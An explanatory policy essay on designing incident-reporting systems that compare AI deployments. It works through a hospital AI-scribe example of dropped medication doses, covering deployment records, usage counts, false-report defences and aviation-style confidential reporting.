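Because the Claude routing fault of 2025 hurt nobody, it would not have been reportable in California, and a fault like it would not be reportable in New York next year. FLARE-AI would accept a report about the fault, but the person filing it could not have named the server. Anthropic received complaints through its own feedback channels, and only Anthropic had the routing records to match with them.

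Laws that apply to one event at a time are especially likely to miss repeated failures. California's threshold of 50 casualties applies to a single incident. If a faulty tool injured one patient in each of 60 hospitals by giving a wrong dose, the state could treat this as 60 small events, and a wrong dose isn't one of the kinds of catastrophe the law lists. Extending the law to near misses wouldn't help either, because a missing dose that a doctor notices isn't close to a catastrophe.

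Article 73 will come closer to allowing a comparison when it takes effect, since serious harm to one person can be enough to require a report. But authorities will see only the severe cases, which are too few to compare deployments. Suppose a note-taking tool that counts as high-risk omits 500 doses a year at hospital A and 60 at each of ten similar hospitals, and one omitted dose in 500 causes serious harm. The authority should expect about one serious incident a year from hospital A and about one from the other ten combined. It would take many years of such reports to show that the tool omitted doses about eight times as often at hospital A, and by then the developer would have replaced it.

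ECRI would accept reports of the wrong doses that doctors caught, which are far more common. But it relies on busy people to send reports, and it doesn't know how many appointments each hospital recorded.

When several companies share a deployment, there may be nobody who has complete information about it. For example, a customer who noticed Kimi K2's malformed tool calls on Together might have complained to that host, to the maker of the agent or to Moonshot. No law in force would have required any of them to pass the complaint on, and Moonshot had no way to know how many requests Together was handling.

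## What would a system built to compare deployments look like?

Comparing deployments requires combining what customers, hosts and developers each know. Most published designs for AI reporting systems are meant instead to find out what kinds of harm AI causes, but designing them raised many of the same questions.

### Where the proposals disagree

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, the closest design to what a comparison needs. People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and acts when the reports meet some condition. For example, a hospital might issue guidance to its doctors once enough reports show that a note-taking tool mishandles medicines taken on a schedule.

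Many reporting systems have only the first component. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has come from considering the complaints together. By contrast, a 2021 study of YouTube by the nonprofit Mozilla combined reports from volunteers, who used a browser extension to flag videos they regretted watching. No single viewer could have discovered that YouTube's own recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, or that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study.

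The administrator can be the developer, an outsider, or an organization that uses the AI. A developer knows when each update went out and can correct a fault, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them secret. An outsider can apply pressure through the press or the courts, but it knows little beyond what the reports contain and often runs out of money. An organization that uses the AI, such as a hospital, can change how its staff use it and complain to the vendor, but on its own it has no other deployment to compare with.

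Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, want reports to go to an independent body. Their design, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published, combines three kinds of reporting:

- Organizations must report certain incidents.
- Individuals and groups may report incidents that the mandate doesn't cover.
- Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups report what they see.

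The government would set minimum requirements for all three so that the data are comparable, and an independent agency would investigate significant incidents. Dixon and Frase leave out complaints that customers send to companies, which is a large omission for comparing deployments because most complaints go there. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European poll in which 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency.

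The proposals also differ on how much to collect. Gailmard and colleagues would begin with a narrow mandate for severe, clearly defined events and accept voluntary reports of everything else. They worry that a broad mandate would overwhelm an agency with poor reports and lead companies to comply superficially. Wei and Heim emphasize the value of near misses, which are far more common than injuries. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Severe events are too rare to provide a basis for comparing deployments, so under a narrow mandate a comparison would depend almost entirely on the voluntary reports.

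Gailmard and colleagues would also send reports through existing agencies where possible, so that a medical device failure goes to the FDA and an aircraft failure to the aviation authorities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) likewise expects that existing regulators could deal with some of the problems that reports reveal. This would avoid a new bureaucracy but scatter the evidence about a model that many industries use. A hospital and a bank that shared a faulty server would complain to different agencies, and neither would see the connection unless the agencies pooled their reports.

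Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries, including nuclear power, dams and aviation, and described any reporting system by seven design choices. The last column of the table lists choices that would suit comparing hospitals that use the same note-taking tool.

| Dimension | Options | A choice for comparing hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
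| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | Clinicians send them; the hospital, the developer and an independent body receive them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | A flaw, a flaw exposed in use, a near miss, or harm | Near misses and harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary reports, mandatory usage counts |
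| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing and testing |

A system's policy goal affects most of its other design choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine for reporting a mistake won't report it. They suggest a separate system for each goal.

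None of the seven dimensions covers which deployment a report concerns or how much people use that deployment, because Wei and Heim deliberately leave out such operational details. Gailmard and colleagues call usage statistics essential but list them among the problems they have not solved. Dai and colleagues tie every report to an "evaluated system", but their examples include a model as broad as Claude, which would combine reports from Amazon's customers with reports from Anthropic's.

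### The minimum report

A useful report needs only five facts from the user: when the problem happened, what the task was, what the user expected, what the system did and what the consequences were. Software can attach the rest as a *deployment record*, which identifies the exact configuration.

| Field | Example | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | April 14, 2:20 p.m. | Software; the user corrects it if necessary |
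| Task | Drafting a clinic note | User, from a short list |
| Expected behavior | Metoprolol, morning and evening | User |
| Actual behavior | Metoprolol, morning only | User; the hospital keeps the draft |
| Consequence | Corrected before signing | User; the hospital updates it later |
| Model version | Version 12 | Developer, or the company that supplies its model |
| Harness build | Build 407 | Developer |
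| Hash of the instructions | 7c41e9 | Developer for its own instructions, hospital for its template |
| Serving region and hardware | Region 2, chip type B | Whoever runs the servers |
| Tools and equipment | Medication list connected, desk microphone | Developer and hospital |

The consequence field needs several options, because the same error can be harmless or dangerous depending on who notices it. In a talk in the slides for Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany describes a patient who had serious side effects from the drug tacrolimus. They decided to stop it, but the AI tool wrote "Continue tacrolimus". A doctor who catches such an error before signing would report a near miss. One who finds it a month later may not know whether the patient kept taking the drug, so the form should also offer "unknown". Longpre and colleagues report that security researchers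 who tried early versions of FLARE-AI complained that some questions lacked this option.

The software should save the deployment record during the appointment, because the developer may release an update before the doctor files the report. An appointment may also involve several requests to different servers, so the record should list the configuration used for each request.

#### Protecting trade secrets

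Comparing two deployments requires knowing only whether their configurations are the same, so the record does not need to include what is in them. This matters because developers may object to a record that would expose how their products work. Wei and Heim note that AI companies have been reluctant to share technical details even when others could learn from them.

A *hash*, a short code that software calculates from a text, makes this possible. Identical texts always give the same hash, and changing one word almost certainly gives a different one. Two hospitals can discover that they use the same instructions without showing them to anyone. An outsider could still guess a short instruction, calculate its hash and see whether it matches. To prevent that, the developer can add a secret phrase to the text before calculating the hash. The developer can also label its chips "A" and "B" without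 revealing which is which.

A dishonest developer could replace the model and keep calling it version 12, so an independent auditor with access to the key would need to check a sample of records against the actual files and servers. Coded labels would still be far better than the current system for automated cars, which lets companies ask NHTSA to withhold the software version altogether.

#### Counting use

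Each deployment also has to provide usage counts, broken down by the same categories as the reports. For the note-taking tool, that means the number of appointments, notes and active clinicians for each combination of hospital, model version, build, instructions, region and hardware. The counts have to include deployments with no reports, or the analyst can't tell a hospital that uses the tool but files no reports from one that has stopped using it.

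The developer can produce these counts automatically, but it benefits from overstating them, since a higher count makes the problem rate look lower. Hospitals could occasionally check the figures against their own appointment records.

With 200 hospitals, three model versions, five sets of instructions and four kinds of chip, 12,000 combinations are possible, and most would have hardly any appointments. The system should therefore store the detailed counts but usually compare one field at a time. Small counts also threaten privacy, because a clinic that reports a single appointment on a given day effectively discloses something about that patient. Reporting monthly totals is safer for such clinics.

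### What clinicians report about a real AI scribe

The study of Abridge's tool by Dai and colleagues shows what material such a system would receive. The tool is an AI scribe, which drafts notes from recorded appointments. A large US hospital system offered several AI scribes to doctors in its outpatient clinics, and using one was optional. Between June 2024 and October 2025, doctors using Abridge could type a comment about a particular note inside the app. All 467 comments came from 55 of the 470 doctors, and medication errors were the largest group of safety problems.

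The comments the researchers set aside as irrelevant to safety were mostly praise or fragments (one group consisted of the single word "comprehensive"). Besides making medication errors, the tool left out discussions of surgical risks, recorded conditions that patients didn't have, and attributed statements to the wrong person. Some doctors complained that it gave too little detail about tapering a drug.

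The team also analyzed 428 survey responses from 279 doctors, only 50 of whom used Abridge. The survey gave a more balanced picture. Some doctors said the tools reduced mistakes, because typing while listening to a patient also causes errors. Others described heavy editing. But a survey response is hard to investigate because it usually describes months of experience. When a comment is attached to one note, someone can compare that note with the recording.

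The researchers didn't try to compare products, and they didn't divide the comments by software version or clinic. To compare two versions of Abridge's tool, they would have needed to know which version was used in each of the 50,123 appointments, not just in the 467 that drew comments.

Many doctors probably correct errors without reporting them. In their proposal for aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues suggest collecting each note's edit history along with the comments, which could reveal some of those corrections. If doctors at one hospital keep adding evening doses to drafts, the tool is probably leaving them out. But edits also reflect doctors' preferences, and they reveal nothing about doctors who don't read the draft. Lee describes a physician who signs a note in five seconds between patients.

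According to Yazdany's slides, the same hospital system is continuing this work by building language models to tag critical safety events in the comments, which would bring it closer to its stated goal of finding problems as they arise.

### From the first report to the reply

In the hospital example from earlier, suppose a cardiologist at hospital A notices that a draft note gives a patient's morning dose of metoprolol but not the evening one. The cardiologist corrects the note, presses a button and answers the short questions in under a minute. The tool attaches the deployment record.

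#### Receiving the report

The report goes to the hospital's safety staff, who keep the recording and the draft because both contain confidential information about the patient. The developer immediately receives the category "omitted dose", the consequence and the deployment record. It receives the doctor's words only after someone has removed anything that could identify the patient. This takes staff time and is never perfect, since even a rare diagnosis can identify someone. But the developer needs details from the doctor's words, such as that the drug is taken twice a day, to know what to test.

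An easy form could attract too many trivial reports. Wei and Heim warn that a system with a very low threshold can be inundated. In the Abridge study, only 77 of 467 comments (16%) were unrelated to safety, which is easy to manage. The problem would be much harder to manage for a public chatbot, because it has far more users and anyone can use a language model to write thousands of plausible complaints.

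One defense against false reports is to give every session a code, require that code in any report about the session, and count each problem once per session. Someone who wants to file 1,000 false reports then needs 1,000 real sessions. Machine-written reports can still be useful. Claude wrote the analysis that accompanied Stella Laurenzo's complaint about Claude Code, and she was right that the product had got worse. Labeling such reports, counting them separately and requiring a person to confirm each one would be better than rejecting them.

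Session codes also make it harder for competitors to damage a rival's product with false reports. An outsider could hardly file any about hospital A, because only its staff have sessions there. A chatbot is more vulnerable, since a competitor can pay for accounts. Dai and colleagues regard "review bombing", in which many people submit hostile reviews together, as a serious concern. False reports might set off an alert, but if tests of the product found nothing wrong, the developer would have lost only the time spent testing. Published rankings based on unverified reports would do much more damage, so the system shouldn't produce them.

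#### Grouping and alert

After six months, nine doctors at hospital A have sent 12 reports of dropped doses. The developer had decided in advance to watch for dropped doses, and the number of reports is high enough to set off its alert.

Lee warns that monitoring in hospitals often amounts to dashboards that nobody has the staff to act on. An alert should therefore go to a named person with a deadline for responding. In this case, that person sorts the 12 reports by each field of the deployment record and finds that hospital A changed its note template partway through the period:

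| Deployment | Appointments | Dropped-dose reports | Reports per 1,000 appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, old instructions | 12,000 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Hospital A, new instructions | 8,000 | 11 | 1.4 |
| Other hospitals | 400,000 | 30 | 0.075 |

Hospital A's report rate was ordinary under its old instructions and rose more than 16-fold after they changed. Different reporting habits between hospitals can't explain the rise, because the same doctors were reporting before and after. If the instructions had no effect, the probability of at least 11 of the 12 reports coming from those 8,000 appointments would be about 1 in 3,000. Even if an analyst had tried ten ways of sorting the reports, the probability of finding a result this unlikely would be at most about 1 in 300.

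There could still be another explanation. The first doctor to notice a dropped dose may have told colleagues, who then began looking for dropped doses, so the developer needs to test the tool itself.

#### Testing and repair

The developer plays 200 recorded mock appointments through the tool, all involving a drug that patients take twice a day. The tool drops a dose in 2 of them with the old instructions and in 30 with the new ones. The developer then removes the new template's lines one at a time, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's system prompt. The fault disappears when the developer removes a line asking for each drug to be described in as few words as possible.

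The hospital can also use the tests to estimate roughly how many errors nobody reported. If a tenth of the 8,000 appointments involved such a drug, and the tool dropped a dose in 15% of those, it dropped about 120 doses. Doctors reported 11, or about 9%. The mock appointments may be easier or harder than real ones, so the true figure could be quite different, but the hospital should assume that many errors went unreported.

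Removing the line prevents new errors but doesn't correct the old ones. Doctors will have fixed some of the 120 notes before signing and missed others. Klang (2026) warns that clinicians and software copy, summarize and reuse signed notes, so a small error can compound across a patient's record. So Hospital A has to search its signed notes for twice-a-day drugs with only one dose listed.

The developer searches for the faulty template's hash and finds it at hospital C, a small hospital that had copied hospital A's template. Hospital C has used the template for 2,000 appointments without reporting a dropped dose. At hospital A's reporting rate, it would have sent only about three reports, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that its notes are correct. The developer can tell hospital C about the fault without waiting for a complaint.

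#### The cost to small hospitals

Hospital C has no analyst and could not have found this fault alone. Its case shows how small deployers could benefit from a shared system, provided that taking part requires little of them. In the same set of slides as Lee's talk, Jodyn Platt reports that hospitals differ widely in their capacity to evaluate AI, and that 65% evaluate it for accuracy and 44% for bias.

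The developer should therefore build the deployment record and usage counts into the product, so that a small hospital only has to name someone to receive reports and warnings. Gailmard and colleagues suggest matching reporting obligations to an organization's size and technical ability. Small developers may need help too. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that machine-readable reports could favor large companies, which have the engineers to connect the reports to their own systems. A free, shared program that produces the deployment record would reduce that advantage.

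#### The reply

Each of the nine doctors at hospital A receives a message with the cause, the date of the repair, a list of their own notes to check, and a request to report any further dropped doses. These doctors have the best chance of noticing if the repair failed. But people who have just heard that a problem is fixed may stop looking for it, so the developer also repeats the mock appointments after later updates rather than relying on a lack of reports.

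### Confidential reporting in aviation

The cardiologist had a reason not to press the button, since a report that a signed note was wrong could become evidence in a lawsuit. Healthcare Dive reports that clinicians are responsible for mistakes in their notes even when AI wrote them, although no malpractice case involving an AI scribe is publicly known. Wei and Heim cite a survey of health care providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports.

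Aviation has the best-known solution to this problem. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. According to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but there was no system for passing the information to other airlines.

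In April 1976, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and others can report anything they believe compromised safety. The FAA pays for the system, but the reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes identifying information, and the FAA gives limited immunity from penalties to people who report. NASA's analysts include people with enough flying experience to understand a pilot's report.

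NASA's system received more than 106,000 reports in 2023 and, according to NASA, has never exposed a reporter's identity. Wei and Heim attribute its success to these protections and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

Gailmard and colleagues recommend similar protection for AI companies that report promptly and openly, unless they have been willfully negligent. Critics could reasonably object that this would deprive injured people of evidence. One compromise is to protect the report but not the facts behind it. A patient's lawyer could still obtain the medical record and the deployment record, but not the cardiologist's message to the safety staff. Legal protection also won't help if companies avoid creating records, which Wei and Heim say firms sometimes do when they fear lawsuits. This is another reason for the software to create the deployment record automatically.

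Confidentiality alone is not enough to get companies to join. NASA also runs a similar system for US railroads, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers would be just as hard to recruit. The companies compete fiercely, and the industry has almost no labor unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programs. Hospitals may have more influence over their suppliers than a voluntary scheme would. A large hospital chain could make the deployment record and usage counts a condition of buying the tool, without waiting for a law.

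A system for comparing AI deployments would also have to keep a code for the deployment when it removes the doctor's name from a report. NASA removes the names of companies as well as people from its aviation reports. Every airline can still learn about a hazard from the remaining text, but no one can tell from it whether the hazard is more common at one airline than at another.

In a clinic with three doctors, that code could nearly identify the person who complained. The administrator could combine such clinics into larger groups before sharing results, but then other clinics and researchers couldn't see a fault confined to a single clinic.
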